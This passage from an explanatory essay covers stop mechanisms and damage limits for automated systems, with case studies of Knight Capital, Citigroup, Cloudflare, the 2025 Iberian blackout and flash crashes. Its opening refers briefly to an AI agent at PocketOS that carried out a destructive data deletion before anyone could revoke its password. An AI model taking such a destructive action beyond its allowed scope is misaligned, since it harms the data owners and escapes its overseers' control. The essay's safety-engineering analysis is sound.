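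Stopping the agent at PocketOS presented neither difficulty. Cancelling one password would have been enough, but nobody had time to do it. Perez treats speed as one aspect of what a stop can technically achieve, not as a separate category, so the classification puts a chemical plant with an hour to spare in the same class as a reactor with nine seconds. The classification is most useful as a checklist for whether an immediate halt is harmless, whether it endangers others, whether the activity continues elsewhere and whether the system can get around it. A designer also has to compare the time needed to respond with the time before harm occurs.

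The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state, but Perez observes that it does not specify what counts as a safe state. For an agent, halting the model may not be enough, because tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent can still take effect. Someone would have to cancel those tasks and instructions as well to reach a safe state.

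### Systems that cannot stand still

An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Likewise, after a single fault on board, an aircraft has to keep flying with whatever still works.

Engineers therefore design degraded states, in which a system does less but keeps doing what matters most. Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. If the computers lose reliable data, they withdraw some protections and leave more to the pilot. This keeps the aircraft controllable, but it gives the crew more to do just as their instruments become less reliable. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched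 off, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and the crew pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

The right state for stopped life-support equipment depends on the patient. Stopping a faulty drug pump is usually safest when it delivers a strong painkiller, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. But if the drug is keeping the patient's blood pressure up, stopping the pump may kill the patient within minutes. A failed ventilator can open a valve to let in room air, which helps only patients who can breathe for themselves. For the others, a nurse has to be close enough to start squeezing a hand-operated bag in time.

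Designers can compare possible states by adding the risk of getting into each one to the risk of staying there:

total risk = *a* + *b* × *t*,

where *a* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *b* the risk per minute afterwards and *t* the number of minutes until help arrives. Suppose a faulty car can stop in its lane, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 in a million, or pull over, with *a* = 11 and *b* = 1. The two are equal at ten minutes. If help takes five, stopping in the lane is safer (11 against 16 in a million). If it takes 30, pulling over is safer (61 against 41).

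A collision changes the balance between pulling over and staying put. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a person is under the car and would be badly hurt if it moved, the risk of pulling over rises by 1,000 in a million. Staying put is then better for the first 16 hours. The numbers are invented, but they show why a car that has hit something it cannot identify should not move until someone has looked underneath.

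The designer may not have the values the formula needs, and *b* can change over time, rising as a battery drains or as more robotaxis stop on the same street. The damaged system must also still be able to reach the chosen state. A car with failed steering cannot pull over, and a state that relies on a remote operator is useless if the fault has cut the connection. Designers therefore usually prepare several states in order of preference, each relying on fewer working parts than the one before.

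A safe stopping state must remain within reach during normal operation. Airlines apply this rule over oceans, where a twin-engine aircraft must stay within an approved flying time of a suitable airport, calculated for flight on one engine. The route may be longer, but if an engine fails, the crew already know where they can land.

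## Limiting the damage done before the stop takes effect

Containment is already in force before anyone notices a failure, whereas a stop has to be triggered. A lorry's speed limiter, for example, keeps the lorry below 56 miles per hour even if the driver has fallen asleep, but the brake does nothing until a person or a device applies it.

Some limits also act as stops. A bank that caps a company card at $5,000 a month refuses every payment beyond that total, which stops a thief from spending more that month. The cap is still containment, because the bank doesn't have to recognise the theft and would refuse an honest purchase over the limit too.

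### Four kinds of limit

Besides a system's speed, its reach and the amount at stake, designers can limit how long it may continue.

| Limit on | Example | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | An agent may delete ten files a second | The loss grows until someone stops the agent |
| Reach | An agent's password opens one database | The agent can destroy everything in that database |
| Amount at stake | A trading program may hold $2 million of shares | The firm can lose the $2 million |
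| Duration | A permission expires after an hour | The system can do an hour's worth of damage |

Limits on rate and duration work well together because they cap the total number of actions. An agent that may delete ten files a second for an hour can destroy at most 36,000 files, even if nobody is watching. Neither limit would have prevented the single deletion at PocketOS, which called for a password that gave access to less data or a cap on the size of a deletion. Armed forces also limit the area and duration of some weapons' operation.

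### How fast a system may run

If a stop takes *T* seconds, counted from the first damage, and the owner can tolerate a loss of *L*, the system may do damage at a rate of at most

*r* = *L*/*T*.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave an example of what happens without such a limit in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A faulty trading program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million, or $6 million a second.

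Suppose the firm can accept only $30 million of mistaken orders. If stopping the program takes two minutes, it can send at most $250,000 of orders a second, or about 42 orders of $6,000 each. Ten copies running at once would share that limit, so each could send about four orders a second. The firm can also calculate the stopping time from the speed it needs. At 1,000 orders a second, it has to stop the program within five seconds, which in practice requires an automatic stop.

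The rule fails for harm that spreads, because the rate does not stay where the designer set it. If the damage starts at a rate *r* and that rate doubles every *d* seconds, the total after *T* seconds is

*r* × (*d*/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1).

If the owner can tolerate losing 600 records and a stop takes 60 seconds, the simple rule allows a loss of ten records a second. But if that rate doubles every ten seconds, the total loss is about 9,100 records, 15 times what the owner can accept. Staying within 600 would require a starting rate of about 0.66 records a second. If the stop took two minutes, the starting rate would have to be about 0.01, while the simple rule would still allow five. Limiting how many records a failure can reach works better here, because a failure confined to a group of 600 records destroys at most 600, however fast it spreads.

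### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the problem began with code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on again.

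In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

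Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw large positions build up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring program raised no alarm, did not display the firm's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The positions collected in an account that also held shares from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where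 it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and new orders now activated it there.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, although Knight realised the loss only when it disposed of the shares. If the firm could have accepted a loss of $5 million and needed 45 minutes to stop the router, the *L*/*T* rule would have allowed the router to lose about $1,850 a second, 1/92 of the actual average.

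### What a limit on exposure would have saved

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. A rough calculation of what a working limit might have saved assumes that the unwanted positions grew evenly to $6.65 billion, that the loss was proportional to their size, that every mistaken trade counted towards the limit, and that the router stopped as soon as it reached the limit.

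| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | – | $460 million |

Even the loosest of these limits would have prevented 85% of the loss. The estimated times are unreliable because the failed repair made the positions grow faster partway through. This error hardly affects the estimated losses, which depend on the size of the limit, not how quickly the router reached it. The estimated losses under the tighter limits are probably too high, since Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

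The assumption of an immediate stop matters more. If orders already on their way had kept trading for ten seconds, they would have added about $25 million of shares and $1.7 million of losses, twelve times the loss under the $2 million limit. A limit that tight might also have blocked ordinary business, because the account had other uses. The SEC mentioned a control that avoids this problem by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router could then never have traded more than customers had ordered.

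### The rule that already applied

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had required limits of this kind for about a year. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade under the broker's name. Their systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks mistaken because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order. The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached the exchange without any such check. The SEC cited an estimate that this practice accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

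Brokers must count orders as exposure when they enter the market, before anyone knows whether they will trade. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades because a fast program can build up too much exposure before its orders trade. However, it lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to trade. If only 5% of a program's orders normally trade, $100 million of orders might count as $5 million. If the program malfunctions and all of those orders trade, the true exposure is 20 times what the broker counted.

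The rule does not set a numerical limit. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) advises brokers to be ready to show why they chose a limit and how it meaningfully restricts their exposure.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

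### A slower mistake at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a far larger error than Knight's that cost much less. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into a field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion.

Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of Citigroup's mistaken sell order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that divided it into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Traders use such programs to get better prices, but this one also limited the rate of selling. Other controls suspended many of the pieces as they began to sell. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes after it began. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what had reached the program. The bank lost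 $48 million.

A cap on the total value of an order would have prevented the loss. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. London did have a warning at $100 million. The trader received it in a pop-up window with 710 others, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A warning that a trader can dismiss with one click limits the damage only if the trader realises that something is wrong.

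### Releasing changes in stages

Knight's error started with a software update. Many companies limit the reach of a bad update by sending it to a small share of computers or customers first and continuing only if nothing goes wrong, a practice engineers call canarying. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's engineering guidance, explains that testing beforehand is not enough because some defects appear only under real use.

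Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, releases new software first to its own employees, then to customers on its free plan, and then to a growing share of its other customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the release system can automatically reverse a release if it detects a problem. Until recently, however, the company sent changes to settings across its whole network within seconds, which let it respond quickly to attacks but also spread mistakes quickly.

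On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a security update when engineers found that an internal testing tool did not support it. They switched the tool off with a "killswitch", a control for disabling faulty rules, which used a faster system that sent the change to the whole network within a minute. The change triggered an old programming error, and Cloudflare (2025) reported that websites accounting for about 28% of its traffic were affected. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes after the change had reached the whole network, and service returned after 25 minutes.

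If the change had gone to 1% of servers first and the affected websites were spread evenly, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed. Automatically reversing it after three minutes would have cut the duration by seven-eighths. A fault this widespread would probably have shown up even on 1% of servers. Staged release is weaker against rare faults, because one that affects a single request in a million might not show up on so few servers.

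A killswitch, like any stop, takes longer to work if it reaches the network in stages. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change settings everywhere at once, and by 2026 it had made gradual release the norm for settings changes too. Where a stop does have to act everywhere within seconds, engineers can test it on a small part of the network before an emergency. Cloudflare had never used the killswitch on a rule of this type.

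Each stage must also expose the change to the conditions that could make it fail. Knight installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle the programme's orders. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of its faulty July 2024 update, which crashed millions of computers.

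### Keeping parts separate

Separation permanently limits how far a mistake can spread, while staged release limits it only during the release. A malicious program that gets into a network of 10,000 computers may infect them all. If the owner divides the network into 50 groups of 200 with no connection between them, a program that gets into one group can infect at most 200 computers.

All connections between groups must be closed. If each of the other 49 groups had a 2% chance of infection through a forgotten link, the expected number of infected computers would roughly double, to about 400. Separate groups can also fail together if they run the same software and receive the same faulty change. In the December outage, Cloudflare's China network and a newer version of its traffic software, which did not contain the programming error, both continued to work normally.

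Cloudflare now runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the least critical group first. A mistake in an update should then affect only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it.

### What limits cost

Limits can slow a system down even when nothing is wrong. Brokers told the SEC that checking every order would delay trading and make it more expensive. The SEC agreed that the market access rule would probably do both, but considered the delay and expense justified. It estimated that the technology would cost the average broker about $51,000 to set up and $47,000 a year to maintain, while one commenter expected more than $2 million a year. Even at $2 million a year, the controls would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss as large as Knight's every 230 years.

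A cap on the total barely restricts legitimate activity if it is higher than the system needs on its busiest legitimate day, but it can also be too high to limit the damage. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions in under two years. After the investigation began, it cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that its business had never needed the higher limits.

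Staged release takes engineers' time, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, argues that staging settings changes makes little sense for smaller companies. The delay from staging need not be serious for a large company. Cloudflare, for example, started more than 50 staged releases of one service in a single week.

### Limits that people raise

People often raise limits under pressure, sometimes for good reasons. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, presumably to avoid false stops. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken sale more than two years later. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

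Increases to a limit should be temporary rather than forbidden, because a limit that can never be raised would be unworkable in unusual conditions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommends that firms approve and document each temporary increase and then return the limit to its original value. If the limit resets automatically, a forgotten increase expires, and anyone who wants to keep it has to ask again, when the immediate pressure may have passed. Someone other than the person requesting an increase should approve it.

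### Many small actions

A limit on each action does not prevent many permitted actions from adding up to a large loss. Knight's mistaken trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have stopped hardly any of them. Capping the total as well can prevent this, but it is difficult when several programs act at once. If ten programs each check the total when $100,000 remains under the cap, and each spends that amount before the total updates, together they spend $1 million.

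One solution is to divide the allowance beforehand. In an example from the SEC, a broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges sets a limit of $200,000 on each. The broker may not raise the limit on one exchange even if the customer has left the limit on another unused. This keeps the total within $1 million without any communication between the exchanges, but a customer who trades on only one of them can use just a fifth of the allowance.

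Even with a cap on its total trading, Knight could not have controlled the trades that other firms' programs made in response to the price changes it caused. No single firm can limit such a chain reaction, which is one reason exchanges can halt trading across the whole market.

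## Power grids and financial markets

When one part of a connected system stops, its load shifts to the other parts. Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 800 megawatts (MW), bring 1,800 MW to a city. If one line fails, the other two must carry 900 MW each, and their protection systems soon disconnect them as well. Each disconnection protects a line from overheating, but together they black out the city.

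When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines and can overload them. Grid operators guard against this with the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. Under this rule, three parallel 800 MW lines may together carry only 1,600 MW, so that any two can carry the full load if the third fails. The rule does not cover several failures in quick succession. Selling can shift between financial exchanges in a similar way. When one exchange stops trading a share, sellers can go to another that has fewer buyers.

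### A grid's layers of protection

Generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment, because the lines store almost none. European generators are synchronized at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). If customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The table gives rough figures for continental Europe.

| Layer | Speed | What it does |
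|---|---|---|
| Relays and circuit breakers | About a tenth of a second | Disconnect a faulty line or machine |
| Automatic load shedding | Less than a second after the frequency crosses a threshold | Cuts off some customers to save the rest |
| Fast reserves | Up to 30 seconds | Raise the output of running plants and batteries automatically |
| Slower reserves | 5 to 15 minutes | Bring the frequency back to 50 Hz and free the fast reserves |
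| Human dispatchers | Minutes to hours | Reroute power and start more plants |

Load shedding is one of the fastest layers but also a last resort. In ordinary trouble the reserves act first, and the frequency never falls far enough to trigger it. Whether the reserves have time depends on the size of the grid. Before anything responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

50 × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz per second,

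where *P* is the missing power, *S* the capacity of the running generators, and *H* the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Engineers call this stored energy inertia.

Suppose a grid with 300,000 MW of running generators loses 3,000 MW, and *H* is 4 seconds. The frequency falls by about 0.06 Hz a second, so it would take 16 seconds to reach 49 Hz, and the fast reserves would have delivered much of their power by then. After the same loss, a grid a tenth of the size would reach 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, and only load shedding could act in time. Connecting grids lengthens the time to harm for this kind of failure, but it also gives other failures a path to spread.

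### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem rather than a frequency problem. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment produces it. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

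In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Iberian grid twice began to swing. The operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the swings had pulled the voltage down. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was within its limits.

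The sequence below follows *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association. The later times come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as solar and wind plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
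| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France opens and the grid collapses |

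Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the investigation, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That was 21 seconds after the transformer tripped.

Most of the solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when large plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the first 48 seconds, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165 Mvar of absorption at once. Each loss raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect, and those disconnections raised the voltage further.

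### Which protections helped

The relays that disconnected the plants protect equipment from high voltage, but many acted too early. At Granada, the main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the relay measured the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, where it was too high. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, infers that the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough to the rising voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the investigators found relays set below the required limits, and some that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass.

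Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for power shortages rather than rising voltage. According to Red Eléctrica, it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and then factories and other customers from 49 Hz. This reduced the power shortage, but it also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and lightened the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. Bialek notes that the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, because too many power plants had already gone offline.

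Imports from France rose to cover the shortfall, reaching about 4,600 MW on the alternating-current lines, and the Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Relays then cut those lines, which kept the collapse from spreading into France. The direct-current link went on exporting 1,000 MW from Spain for another two and a half seconds. Operators had switched it to constant power to damp the earlier swings, which was right at 12:20, but 13 minutes later the setting was harmful because it kept power leaving Spain during the collapse.

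People could do little in the final minute. Spain's shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically. Red Eléctrica had asked a gas plant to start up to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the rise.

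The investigators' simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. A lack of fast voltage control therefore explains the cascade better than a general shortage of spinning generators does. Responsibility is more disputed. Red Eléctrica, which ran the grid and has an interest in where the blame falls, stresses that conventional power plants failed to absorb the reactive power they should have. The final report also found that some plants fell short. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the power companies.

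Some of the rules for judging grid incidents are also written for slower events. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report that a blog reposted in March 2026. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this overvoltage did not qualify, even though it helped cause a blackout in two countries.

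Albustami and Taha propose checking in advance whether the next event could set off such a cascade. Their program estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, such as the loss of a transformer, and calculates which relays would trip before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused further trips. Grid operators would often lack the necessary data, since many relays measure voltages inside privately owned plants. The program does not classify a plant as safe if its data are missing, which could produce many warnings on a poorly monitored grid.

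### Restoring the grid

The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and took most of a day to restore. A power plant usually needs electricity for its pumps and controls before it can start, so operators cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. Spain drew power from France and Morocco and used "black-start" plants, which can start without outside power. Portugal began with two such plants and later received help from Spain (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

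Operators restore a grid by building up small working areas, called islands, and then joining them. They have to add customers and generators to each island in step. If an operator reconnects a town that uses 50 MW to an island with only 40 MW to spare, the island may collapse again. Rooftop solar panels make this harder because they can start feeding power into an island outside the operator's control. Attempts to build up islands failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring areas. Phone systems at some power companies also failed, but the main grid operators' systems kept working.

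Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid was restored at about 04:00, after more than 15 hours. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that 99.95% of Spanish demand was back by 07:00. The French and Moroccan grids had kept running because their links to Spain disconnected, so they could supply power for the restart. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

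They also recommended controlling the shunt reactors automatically, having plants respond to voltage, and adopting defence plans that can detect a fast voltage rise. In October 2025 Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Large customers can disturb a grid by disconnecting from it suddenly. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line in the part of Virginia served by the electricity company Dominion. According to the January 2025 *Incident Review* from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, the grid's relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds and then tried to reconnect the line. Relays normally do this because many faults are brief, but this one was permanent. The attempts caused five more faults, making six in 82 seconds, and the relays cleared each within 66 milliseconds.

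Every fault made the local voltage dip. Data centres protect their computers from dips by switching to batteries or generators. Many systems return to the grid within moments, but some data centres also count the dips. After three in a minute, a typical counter switches the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and data centres drawing about 1,260 MW switched to backup power for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it disconnected by the data centres' own equipment.

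Both automatic systems worked as designed. The relays isolated the fault and tested whether the line could return to service, and the data centres kept their computers running. The problem came from the interaction between the two systems, which neither designer controlled. A longer wait between attempts to reconnect the line might have kept the count below three, but it would also leave customers without a working line for longer after a brief fault. NERC advises grid companies to take this into account when they set the timing.

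Losing demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. In this event, the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 Hz. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that produces reactive power. The event did not cause a blackout, but it was a warning, because high voltage can make generators disconnect, as it did in Spain, and data centres keep growing. Cutting off a large data centre to stop an AI system would cause the same sudden loss of demand.

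A similar amount of demand dropped off in the same area on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, recorded its largest such event on 22 July 2026. Its control room reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Human dispatchers were fast enough because the automatic layers had already kept the grid stable. NERC, the reliability body, concluded in its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) that it had to act immediately to reduce the risks from large computing sites. Data centres that tolerate more dips would disturb the grid less, but their owners would have to accept more risk to their equipment.

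### The crash of 6 May 2010

A selling program can disturb a market much as a tripping plant disturbs a grid. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investment firm used one to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

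Such a limit normally spreads sales out, but it fails when volume rises without a matching rise in demand. The program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchange 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which they exchange 40,000. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts, then sold them and began trading contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds, according to the joint report that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume without adding much demand, so the program sold faster.

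The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's "Stop Logic" paused trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The original program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery cannot be explained by the program stopping.

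A five-second pause is too short for most people to reconsider an investment, but long enough for trading programs to submit new buy orders. The sequence suggests that a lack of immediate buyers had pushed the price down further than investors' views justified. It does not prove the pause caused the whole recovery, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares kept falling as traders withdrew from them, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, whereas a grid operator cannot undo the effects of a blackout.

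During the May 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. Regulators hypothesized in their preliminary report that this difference had worsened the disruption, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Sellers could send their orders elsewhere, while buyers waiting in New York could not easily meet them. This hypothesis gave regulators a reason to make exchanges act together. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports.

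### Today's halts and price bands

The United States has since replaced that rule with price bands for individual stocks and tightened its market-wide trading halts.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Fall reaches 13% | Another 15-minute halt |
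| Market-wide, level 3 | Fall reaches 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Band for large companies' shares | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% above or below that average | Same |

Cheaper shares have wider bands. The bands block trades at extreme prices immediately and pause trading only if the pressure continues, so they combine containment with a stop. A brief error, such as one mistaken order, may therefore cause no halt. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only the 20% level can stop the whole market.

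Halting many shares separately can make the funds that hold them hard to value. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders work out the value of such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. With some of those prices missing, they could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

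### Do halts speed up selling?

A trader who expects a market to close may sell earlier than planned, while it is still possible. If many traders do this, prices fall faster towards the threshold that triggers the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example of a market falling faster after a trading halt is China in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index took about 132 minutes of trading to fall 5%. At that pace, another two percentage points would have taken about 53 minutes, but after the halt they took about six. On 7 January the index fell 5% in about 12 minutes, and trading ended for the day within about two minutes of reopening. China suspended the rule that evening.

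The acceleration is consistent with a magnet effect, but other causes could have contributed. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Traders may also have used the halt to absorb bad news and decide to sell. A second halt was likely in any case because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models a market whose investors disagree about its prospects. In the model, the possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the chance of reaching the threshold rises as prices approach it. The result shows that rational traders could produce a magnet effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits by David Cho and colleagues found that share prices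 rose faster as they neared the upper limit, and found weaker evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit.

A 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual, however, found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange. A share that reached its limit there went into a short auction in which traders could still place orders, so they had less reason to rush. The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and the index did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and four halts during one crisis are a small sample. But the contrast with China suggests that wide gaps between thresholds and a prompt return to trading reduce the incentive to rush.

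### A market can be paused, a grid cannot

A paused market stays roughly as it was. Investors still own their shares, and exchanges can use the time to collect orders and find a price at which trading can resume. During a pause, someone who needs cash cannot sell, and prices elsewhere may become unreliable, but there is more time to respond. A five-second pause helped trading programs, and a 15-minute pause is long enough for people to take part in the decision.

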